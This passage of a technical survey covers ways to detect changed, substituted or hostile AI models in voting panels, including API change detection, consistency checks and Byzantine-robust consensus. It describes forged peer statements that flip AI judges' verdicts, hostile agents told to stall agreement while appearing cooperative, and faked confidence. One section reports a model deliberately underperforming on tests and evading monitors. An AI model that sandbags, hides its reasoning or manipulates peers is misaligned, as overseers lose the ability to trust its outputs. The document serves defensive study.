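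This test uses the same scores as CUSUM but multiplies them instead of adding them, and it never resets. Having no reset makes the guarantee possible, but it also means a long good record can hide a recent change. The test works best from a known date. If a provider announces an update, the operator can start M at 1 on that day, and a fall to 70% would bring M to 20 in about 42 votes. When the date is unknown, CUSUM is more practical, though the operator could also start a new test every week and give each a small share of the 5%.

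Both methods assume that one vote's result doesn't affect the next, but real items often come in groups. The 1,189 questions in Kota's oracle study, for example, came from 703 prediction markets. If a witness misreads one market's rules, it may disagree with its peers on every question from that market, and a single mistake could look like a lasting change. Counting each group as one vote is safer.

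### Changes behind a model's interface

Most operators reach their witnesses through an API that accepts a prompt and returns only text, so they can miss a change of model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Resellers may also substitute a cheaper model on purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread substitution among the unofficial APIs it audited. One was sold as GPT-5, but its output matched that of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

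A direct check compares samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected several answers to each prompt from an API and from a trusted reference, such as the model's published weights. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they had the same character or word fragment, and computed

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the API − 2 × similarity between the two,

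where each term is an average over pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero. To learn how large it can get by chance, they repeated the calculation on pairs of samples that both came from the reference.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test caught a typical alteration, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as a different company's model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

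The operator can test a closed model for changes without access to its weights by comparing the API's current output with its earlier output. However, a difference in text does not necessarily mean a difference in votes. On a coding task, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. One provider disclosed that it reused stored answers to similar prompts, which could hide a change from anyone who keeps sending the same questions.

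Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper way to check every day. At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word, most prompts produce the same first word every time, and a small change in the model rarely alters it. For a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which only one word appears. To find these "border inputs", the researchers sent very short prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later compared three new answers per prompt with that record.

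The study monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change, defined as at least four days on one side of a threshold followed by at least four on the other. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight: the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a newer and larger one. The other seven had no direct confirmation, so the study doesn't establish a false-alarm rate. Hourly checks with this method would cost an estimated $0.52 per endpoint per year, but more than a fifth of the 131 endpoints in a separate search had no usable border inputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that tracks the probabilities a model assigns to words and can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints it reached on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, return those probabilities.

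Border inputs show that something changed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an endpoint behaves like a particular model. The researchers repeatedly ask the endpoint to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the endpoint's choices with those of the official API. If the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 tries and the suspect endpoint picks it in 20 of 50, the chi-squared statistic is 7.9 and the p-value is 0.005. The researchers combine five such p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest. If the other four questions showed nothing unusual, with p-values near 0.5, the combined p-value would be about 0.025, low enough to reject the endpoint at the 5% level.

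Miao and colleagues tested every ordered pair among 16 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. With 50 answers to each of the five questions, the test clearly separated the genuine model from substitutes on average, even when both came from the same family. A check cost less than five cents for each of the four models in their cost analysis. But the test sometimes rejected the right model because the endpoint's configuration had changed. Such a rejection can still be useful to a panel, because a new system prompt may change a witness's votes too.

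Partial substitution is harder to catch. Suppose G's provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model that matches the peer majority 70% of the time. G's overall agreement falls only from 85% to 83.5%, and the CUSUM above would hardly react. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It runs the claimed model locally and scores each answer by how surprising its words are to that model:

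z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so *API-TAIL* first adjusts the temperature until the average score is close to zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with the genuine model's counts under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer. Under the same calibration, the company's adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of the rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) caught none of the 10% substitutions.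 *API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, so an operator can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

### When witnesses read one another

A witness can also change its votes because of what its peers write. Kota gave 1,189 questions with known outcomes from the exchange Kalshi to three models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 nano in the text, but GPT-4o in the results tables). In one run, the models voted independently, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. In another run, each model voted, read the other two models' reasons and could then revise its answer. Accuracy in that run was 76.1%.

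Kota attributes the fall to confident but wrong models that talked correct ones out of their answers. The study's counts do not support this explanation. The models revised only 88 of 3,567 votes, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Yet among the questions that both runs covered, the panel got 117 wrong in the discussion run that it got right in the independent run, and the reverse happened on only 37. Even if each of the 45 harmful revisions had made the panel miss a different question, 72 of the 117 would remain unexplained.

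The gap was already there before any model had read another's reasons:

| | Independent run | Run with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with unanimous blind votes | 978 | 1,002 |
| Accuracy when blind votes were unanimous | 88.3% | 80.2% |
| Final accuracy | 83.4% | 76.1% |

Kota describes the first round of discussion as identical to the independent run, but the two runs' results differed by eight points on unanimous questions. Both runs used the same questions and were supposed to use the same models and evidence, so they serve as a repeated test on fixed items. The eight-point gap suggests that something changed between the runs, perhaps a model version, a prompt or a setting. The study is therefore weak evidence that discussion itself lowers accuracy by seven points.

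The discussion run is evidence that unanimity reached after discussion is less reliable than unanimity in blind votes. The blind votes were split on 187 questions. After discussion, the models became unanimous on 58 of these but were right on only 56.9% of them, compared with 80.2% when they had agreed from the start. An operator who saw only the final votes would have counted both groups as unanimous. In the independent run, a split vote was a useful warning, since the majority was then right only 57.8% of the time. The blind votes were unanimous with high average confidence on almost half of the questions, and accuracy on those was 97.9%.

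Kota's models read what their peers had actually written, whereas *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested the effect of a forged statement. Seven judges from seven companies each looked at an image and chose the better of two responses to a question about it. Shu then had an outside model write a confident, plausible but false statement about the image, and showed it to the judges as another panel member's independent judgment.

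The forged statements overturned 35.4% of verdicts that had been correct on one dataset and 33.2% on another. The rate for individual judges ranged from 17.1% to 47.9%. Genuine mistakes by peers overturned fewer correct verdicts, 23.6% and 12.5%, though the second figure comes from only 38 cases. The forgeries also differed from the genuine mistakes in length and style, so the comparison doesn't show that forgery itself makes a statement more persuasive. In a separate test, Shu showed judges their own earlier statements, labelled either as their own or as a peer's, and the label made almost no difference.

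The attacker in this experiment must be able to alter the messages that pass between judges, for example by breaking into the software that runs the panel. Shu's defence uses answers the attacker has not altered. Before any judge sees a peer's statement or the two responses, each one answers a question about the image on its own. When a quoted statement arrives, the software compares it with the majority of the other judges' blind answers. If they conflict, it discards the quote, and the judge's original verdict stands.

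On the larger dataset, this check rejected 84.9% of the false forgeries and 4.9% of the genuine correct statements. The forgeries' net effect on accuracy shrank from −20.3 points to −0.5. The check also rejected 15.1% of forged statements that happened to be true. The rates for false and true forgeries add up to 100%, as expected if the check simply followed the blind majority and that majority was right 84.9% of the time.

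The defence would fail if most judges misread the image in the same way, because the check would then accept a forgery that repeats their mistake and reject a true statement that corrects it. Shu acknowledges that the defence depends on a trustworthy majority and evaluated it only in simulation. Rejected quotes are also poor evidence of an attack. If one quote in a hundred were forged and nearly all the others were correct, the check would reject about five genuine quotes for every forgery. These false rejections do little harm as long as the operator only ignores the quotes and doesn't accuse whoever seems to have written them.

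### Why blind votes should come first

Discussion can hide a hostile witness from every detector that uses agreement. Suppose G gives a false answer to an item that its six peers would all get right. If everyone votes blind, G disagrees with the peer majority and its CUSUM rises. But suppose the peers read G's argument before they vote, and each independently has a 35% chance of switching, roughly the rate in Shu's experiment. In 12% of such cases, at least four peers switch and the majority sides with G. In another 24%, the peers split three to three and the item is dropped from G's record. G's attacks therefore count as disagreements only 65% of the time, and the honest peers that G persuades also accumulate disagreements.

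The operator can't recover the blind votes later, because asking a witness again produces a new vote, possibly from a model that has since changed. The software should therefore collect and lock every blind vote before it shares any reasons among the witnesses, and store revised votes separately. Detectors can then run on the blind votes, while the revisions show which witnesses changed their answers and what they had just read. If a witness's blind votes are steady but its revisions have started to go wrong, the operator should look first at the messages it received.

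## Checking whether a witness's reasoning is consistent

A detector that compares a witness with its peers fails when most of the peers are wrong. Checking the witness's votes against each other avoids this problem. If G votes yes on both a claim and its negation, one of those votes is wrong, regardless of how the other six witnesses voted or who controls them. The operator can detect this error without an answer key or the assumption of an honest majority.

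### Asking related questions

The simplest check is to ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. The operator can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the evidence. Other checks use a second question whose answer has a fixed logical relation to the first. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one forecast is wrong.

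Suppose a witness gives a claim a probability of 0.70 and, in a separate call, gives its negation 0.45. Exactly one of the two is true, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.15, a violation of 0.15. If these were the prices of two tickets, each paying $1 if its statement is true, anyone who bought both would pay $1.15 and get back $1. The inconsistency would not show up in yes/no votes, because 0.70 would become a yes to the claim and 0.45 a no to its negation.

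Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn the betting idea into a score. It is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a market with logarithmic payouts. For a claim with probability a and a negation with probability b,

score = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For 0.70 and 0.45, the two roots are 0.620 and 0.367, and the score is 0.024. This pair fails the check because its score is above the threshold of 0.01, which is roughly the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The same error scores higher when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a sum of 1 by 0.10, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they score 0.057. A second, "frequentist" score measures how many standard deviations the answers lie from those of a coherent forecaster that estimates each probability from random samples.

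Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks on forecasters built on models available in 2024, using questions from prediction platforms and questions generated from news articles. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed four of the checks and how closely violations correlated with forecasting error across all the forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

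| Check | Rule | Failures, platform questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation with error, platform | Correlation with error, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

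The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check correlated with accuracy positively on one set and negatively on the other. These correlations come from a small number of forecasters and may arise partly because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve their accuracy.

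Newer models do better on simple checks, but not all of them do well. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly. In the paper's own test of 480 pairs, the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B leaned towards "no" on both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Its average violation was 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from the first word of its answer, and 0.122 when they asked it to write the probability down. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the sums were mostly too low with one method and slightly too high with the other. A flag for inconsistency may therefore reflect how the operator extracts the probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced violations, although the training did not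 target consistency.

In harder checks, the witness has to break a judgment into parts. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 that a news source is careful, and a probability that the source's report is true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. When asked directly how likely the report is to be true, it should then answer 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put such questions to seven current models, asking for each part in a separate call. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities calculated from their parts by less than two percentage points on average. Other models had much larger gaps, especially on claims that joined several facts.

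### Preferences that go in circles

A witness that compares answers in pairs can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) draws on a measure that the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced for testing human judges. It counts the circular sets of three, d, among n answers. For an odd number of answers, the coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n).

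Seven answers form 35 sets of three, of which at most 14 can be circular. A witness with two circular sets has a ζ of 1 − 2/14 = 0.86. A witness that chooses at random would produce about nine circular sets.

Chance alone can produce a few circles. If a witness picks the better answer with probability p in every comparison, a share p(1 − p) of its sets of three will be circular. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found circles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random reversals in about 5%, 14% and 19% of comparisons would produce those rates. Circles are also common when the answers are nearly equal in quality, as *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) points out, so a single circle is weak evidence against a witness.

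*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether chance alone explains models' circular preferences. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies that it prefers A to C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this rule on every dataset by more than sampling noise could explain. Circular preferences are therefore grounds for flagging a witness only if it has more of them than its peers do on the same items.

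Other scores detect contradictions that involve only two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how much a judge's preference changes when the two answers swap places, and the fewest changes that would make all its preferences fit one ranking. *TrustJudge* (2025) compares a judge's preferences with its scores, so a judge that gives two answers 4 and 3 points but prefers the second is inconsistent. It also treats a preference between two answers with equal scores as inconsistent. That seems too strict on a five-point scale, where a real difference in quality may be worth less than a point.

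### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a witness's answers vary when only something irrelevant changes. Pavlíček and colleagues took a vote of five readings, with the evidence reordered between readings. Even at temperature zero, all five readings gave the same verdict on only 200 of the 300 claims. If only one reading differed from the rest on each of the other 100 claims, two readings chosen at random would still disagree on 40% of those claims, or 13% of all 300.

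Some changes of verdict do not affect whether the answer is right. On 24 claims, or 8%, one of the single reading and the majority of five was right and the other wrong. In an earlier set of 100 claims, a single reading and a vote over reordered passages differed in this way on 10.

Inconsistency counts against a witness only if it exceeds the witness's ordinary instability, measured here by how often its vote changes when only the order of the evidence changes. Suppose G votes on 300 claims and their negations and contradicts itself on 45 claims, or 15%. If reordering the evidence changes its vote on 40 claims, the gap is 1.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.8, which is too small to show anything beyond ordinary instability. With 90 contradictions, the gap would be 16.7 points, or about five standard errors.

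The same reasoning applies to probabilities. If repeated readings of each question have a standard deviation of 0.08, the sum of two readings has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2 ≈ 0.11. The violation of 0.15 in the example is then only 1.3 standard deviations from zero. If the readings have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the same violation is more than five standard deviations from zero.

Li and colleagues measured a floor of this kind for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They sent every question twice and calculated that a perfectly coherent model with the same random variation would have an average violation of 0.013. Jev's was 0.064, about five times as high. But this floor accounts only for variation between identical requests. When they described the same event as "not X" and as "Y or Z", Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average. Much of its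 violation could therefore come from sensitivity to wording.

Potash separates the two by asking each question in three wordings. Let the gap be the difference between a direct answer and the combined parts. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, which Potash subtracts:

persistent gap² = average over items of (mean gap)² − noise variance / 3.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap (0.26 on a log-odds scale) and about the same noise. But GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, which is compatible with zero, while Gemini's was 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging several answers from GLM would remove most of its inconsistency, but Gemini's would remain.

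### Witnesses that are consistently wrong

Inconsistency is a useful sign that an individual answer may be wrong. Within each of Potash's seven models, items with larger gaps between the two estimates also had larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

Consistency is much weaker evidence that a witness is right. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster that gives every question a probability of 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. So does a witness that reverses every answer. If it gives a true claim a probability of 0.10 and the claim's negation 0.90, the two sum to 1, as the negation check requires.

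Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often models repeat a wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models the same questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The larger model was therefore consistent more often, but its consistent answers were less reliable.

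These models are more than a year old, and some of the GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys. A smaller test of newer models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of 48 questions. It was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ding collected only ten answers per question in this test and treats it as exploratory.

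Changing the order of the answer options revealed a weakness that repeating the question had missed. gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content across three orders on only 35% of 48 questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. An operator who only repeats the question would mistake this habit for confidence.

### Checking the stated reasons

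When a witness explains its vote, the operator can check the explanation as well as the vote. Code can check whether a quotation appears in the source, but it usually takes a person or another model to judge whether the quotation supports the vote.

Pavlíček and colleagues combined the two checks in a procedure they call a Tribunal. Language models in two roles propose quotations that support or refute the claim, and code confirms that every quotation exists. An auditor model then reads the claim, the evidence and the quotation without knowing how the proposer interpreted the quotation. Code accepts a finding only if the auditor interprets the quotation the same way and the finding meets some further rules. The procedure then either reaches a verdict from the accepted findings or abstains.

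Across six combinations of models, the procedure accepted between 48% and 58% of the proposed findings, and its verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time. A single judge running on the 9-billion-parameter model was right on 75% of the claims it decided, so surviving the checks was only a modest sign of accuracy. Still, replacing a judge's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points, although it overturned 4% to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts.

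One case shows how a real quotation can be used to support a wrong verdict. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the researchers had deliberately supplied only passages written for other claims. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365, and both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim. The 9-billion-parameter auditor accepted the quotation as a refutation, but a 27-billion-parameter auditor rejected it.

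The checks can also reject good reasons. Three passages put tourism's share of Kenya's economy between 8.2% and 10.9%, which refutes a claim that it is 24%. The 27-billion-parameter proposers and auditor agreed on this, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim did not state a time period, and all six versions of the procedure abstained. Results also depended heavily on the auditor. With the same proposer model, the smaller auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and the larger one accepted 68. An operator who flags a witness for unsupported reasons may therefore be measuring how strict the checker is.

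The researchers scored only the verdicts, so these figures do not measure how often the reasoning was sound. In their earlier experiment, the Tribunal corrected three of a judge's wrong verdicts, but when the researchers read the reasoning behind those corrections, they found it unsound in two cases.

An operator can also compare two witnesses' reasons to see whether they are suspiciously alike. Quoting the same relevant passage means little, because both witnesses read the same evidence. An identical misquotation or a reference to the same non-existent document is more suspicious, particularly if the witnesses voted blind. Even then, the cause may be innocent. In the React 365 case, the two proposers were running on the same model, and both misread the same irrelevant passage even though they could not see each other's findings.

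There is little direct evidence on how accurately similarity between written reasons identifies copying or common control. Shared wrong answers are the closest measured equivalent, and Ding and the studies of shared errors above found them between models from different companies more often than chance would predict. A comparison of reasons would also need a baseline for how often other pairs of witnesses give equally similar reasons on the same items.

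### Whether the reasons produced the vote

Every check of stated reasons assumes that the explanation has something to do with how the model reached its vote. One way to test this is to remove the evidence the witness cites and ask again. If the vote changes no more often than the noise floor, the witness probably did not need that evidence, although another passage may have supported the same answer.

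Pavlíček and colleagues ran a broad version of this test by removing all the evidence that human fact-checkers had attached to each claim. Their 9-billion-parameter judge had decided 203 claims with that evidence, and it returned the same verdict on 33 of them (16%) without it. Some of the remaining passages may have happened to be relevant, and the model may have remembered some of the claims from training. In either case, an explanation that cited the fact-checkers' evidence would not have described what the verdict depended on.

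Many current models also write a chain of thought, working text that comes before the answer. It may be closer to the cause of a vote than an explanation written afterwards, but a model can learn to control it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could also evade the monitors on some sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can read Astra's reasoning.

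These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so they don't show that it hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions and found no sign of hidden messages in its text. But deliberate underperformance is what a hostile witness would need to do, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

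Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a model runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. Their main concern was that other companies would copy and extend the design until models' reasoning became completely opaque. If that happened, an operator could still catch a witness that cites an invented document by looking for the document in the record. But a convincing explanation would not be a reason to clear a witness whose votes were flagged.

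## Experiments with a faulty or hostile model planted in the group

In ordinary use, an operator may never learn whether a detector was right to flag a witness. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a bad member. The experiments so far come from research on fault-tolerant groups of AI agents, whose members usually discuss a question before settling on one answer. Most measure whether the group still answers correctly, and few measure how often a detector finds the bad member or wrongly flags an honest one.

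### Byzantine members and honest disagreement

The Honest Quorum Problem concerns members that follow the rules, whereas a Byzantine member may break them in any way, even by staying silent. In the classical theory, a group of n members can tolerate f Byzantine members only if n > 3f. The group can't wait for f members that may never reply, and f of those that do reply may be lying. That could leave only n − 2f honest replies, which outnumber the f lies only if n > 3f. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members.

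The classical theory also expects honest members to sign exactly the same value. Xu and Ounis (2026) point out in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that honest language models given the same evidence write different texts that mean the same thing. Honest models can also be wrong, so Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, count as Byzantine both faulty members, which follow the rules but answer incorrectly, and adversarial members, which ignore the rules. Most of their groups of seven contain two weak models and one adversary, so they exceed the classical limit by one Byzantine member.

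Language models can fail to agree even when none of them is trying to prevent agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of those numbers. A short program could solve this by having every agent adopt the lowest number. The agents, running on the small open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, had up to 50 rounds to discuss, but could end the game early if two-thirds of them voted to stop.

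Only 41.6% of 600 games without a hostile agent ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four agreed more often (46.6%) than groups of sixteen (33.3%). The larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% when the prompt did not mention hostile agents to 59.1% when it warned that there might be some.

The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. The hostile agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, and they could adapt to the conversation. They mostly made the honest agents run out of time, and rarely caused the group to stop on an invalid result. The stopping rule made this easy, because with four hostile agents in a group of twelve, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop. The experiment had no detector, and a detector that checked only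 final answers would have missed most of the damage.

### Weighting members by their stated confidence

One defence gives more confident members more influence. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls its version CP-WBFT. Each member gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts the answer of any connected member that is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

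They report that the method works even when six of seven members are Byzantine, though those six were weaker models with no hostile instructions. In the version that uses stated confidence, the one "honest" member ran on GPT-4o-mini and the other six on GPT-3.5-turbo. They used ten questions per dataset, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong.

On school mathematics, with every member connected to every other, the members were right 70% of the time before they exchanged answers. Even if GPT-4o-mini was right on all ten questions, the six "Byzantine" members averaged at least 65%. After the exchange, the group was right on nine of the ten. The majority of seven independent members, each right 70% of the time, would be right on 87% of questions, so this result doesn't show much benefit from the confidence weights. On ten questions about safe and unsafe requests,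 the group was right on only three.

A second version estimates a model's confidence with a simple classifier, trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The honest member was Llama 3.1 8B and the other six were Llama 3 8B. Before the exchange, average accuracy was exactly one-seventh, which fits one member that was always right and six that were always wrong. Afterwards the group was right on all ten questions in both datasets. On a larger test, the classifiers were right 84% to 95% of the time, so the perfect scores are probably due in part to which questions were chosen. This version also needs access to every member's activations, which an operator doesn't have for a closed model or one that someone else runs.

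Stated confidence is easy to fake. Suppose witnesses A to F all vote yes with a confidence of 0.90, and G votes no with a confidence of 1.00. Under CP-WBFT, all six switch to no. Lee and colleagues tested this attack with adversaries that replayed answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The next table shows the results alongside those for Lee and colleagues' own method.

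### Scores from the members who receive an answer

That method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores members' claims about their own confidence. Each member scores its own answer and every answer it receives. It discards up to F answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst, and revises its answer using the rest. The operator chooses F in advance. The members repeat these steps for six rounds, which takes 91 model calls per question in a group of seven, compared with seven calls for a simple vote.

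The table shows results for groups of seven with every member connected. The first four tests had four strong members, two weak ones and one adversary, while the last had four strong members and three adversaries. F was 3, the combined number of weak and hostile members.

| Test | Strong model | Strong members' first answers | Group with CP-WBFT | Group with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
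| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

A single lying model reduced CP-WBFT's accuracy to zero on the AIME competition problems. SAC kept the group's accuracy close to that of a strong member working alone. On HMMT-25, however, a simple majority vote before any discussion would have scored 100%, because all four strong members were right on every problem and would have outvoted the three adversaries. Six rounds of SAC reduced the score to 93.3%.

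The comparison also favors SAC, because the attack targets a weakness that only CP-WBFT has. SAC never uses the false confidence, so the attack gives it only an unconvincing wrong answer. A harder test would use a wrong answer written to persuade the other members. In Shu's experiment, forged quotations from peers written this way overturned about a third of correct verdicts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one hostile behavior, and that an overconfident member might discard correct answers.

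On 30 MATH problems, SAC's accuracy rose as adversaries replaced the group's weak members, from 83.3% with one adversary to 86.7% with two and 93.3% with three. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so this rise may be chance. With nine members, one of them hostile, SAC scored 86.7% and CP-WBFT 33.3%. SAC discards answers from members it scores poorly, but these tests did not measure how often the discarded answers came from an adversary. They therefore give only accuracy, with no detection or false-flag rate.

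### Robust averages of evaluators' scores

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer independently and separate evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual contradiction and logical consistency. The system combines the score sheets for each answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. One extreme score sheet moves this point much less than it would move an average. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

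The workers ran on open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the evaluators on stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. DecentLLMs selected a correct answer on 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo reports 64 and 50 for two existing voting methods, but simulated them by assuming which answer each would accept. With nine workers, these would be the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers, so part of DecentLLMs' advantage comes from comparing the top-ranked answer with lower-ranked ones. Jo didn't compare DecentLLMs with an ordinary majority vote among the workers.

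The test with hostile evaluators used a single question. Nine honest workers answered it, and Jo altered a tenth worker's answer by inserting an advertisement and changing numbers. Eight honest evaluators and one to seven hostile ones scored the answers. The hostile evaluators gave the altered answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but with seven it chose the altered one.

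Honest evaluators still outnumbered hostile ones at that point, eight to seven. The hostile score sheets were identical, so they all pulled the geometric median in the same direction, while the honest ones differed and their pulls partly cancelled out. Taking the ordinary median of each answer's total score would have avoided the failure on this question. By the scores in the paper, two correct answers would have tied for first place with 66 points, and the altered answer would have received 39.

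### Requiring a larger winning margin

Xu and Ounis found that two hostile members could exploit a tie-break rule. Their groups had ten agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and voted on whether evidence supported a claim about the climate, refuted it or was insufficient. On one claim, five of the eight honest members voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". The two hostile members also voted "support", creating a five–five tie that the protocol's tie-break rule resolved in favour of "support".

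One remedy is to accept an answer only if it leads by more votes than there are hostile members. If two members are hostile and an answer leads by three, removing the hostile votes still leaves it ahead. Under this rule, the group always chooses the answer with the most honest votes, or no answer at all. This guarantee requires the operator to know the maximum number of hostile members, and it does not prevent errors that the honest members share.

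The stricter rule leaves more claims undecided. On 50 claims, the original protocol decided 90% and went against the honest members' leading answer once. With a required lead of one vote, it decided 88% and made no such error. With a lead of three, it decided 72%, or 64% when the hostile members could read the honest ones' proposals before voting. The one-vote rule seems a reasonable compromise, but zero errors on 50 claims is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%.

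### Detectors trained on messages between members

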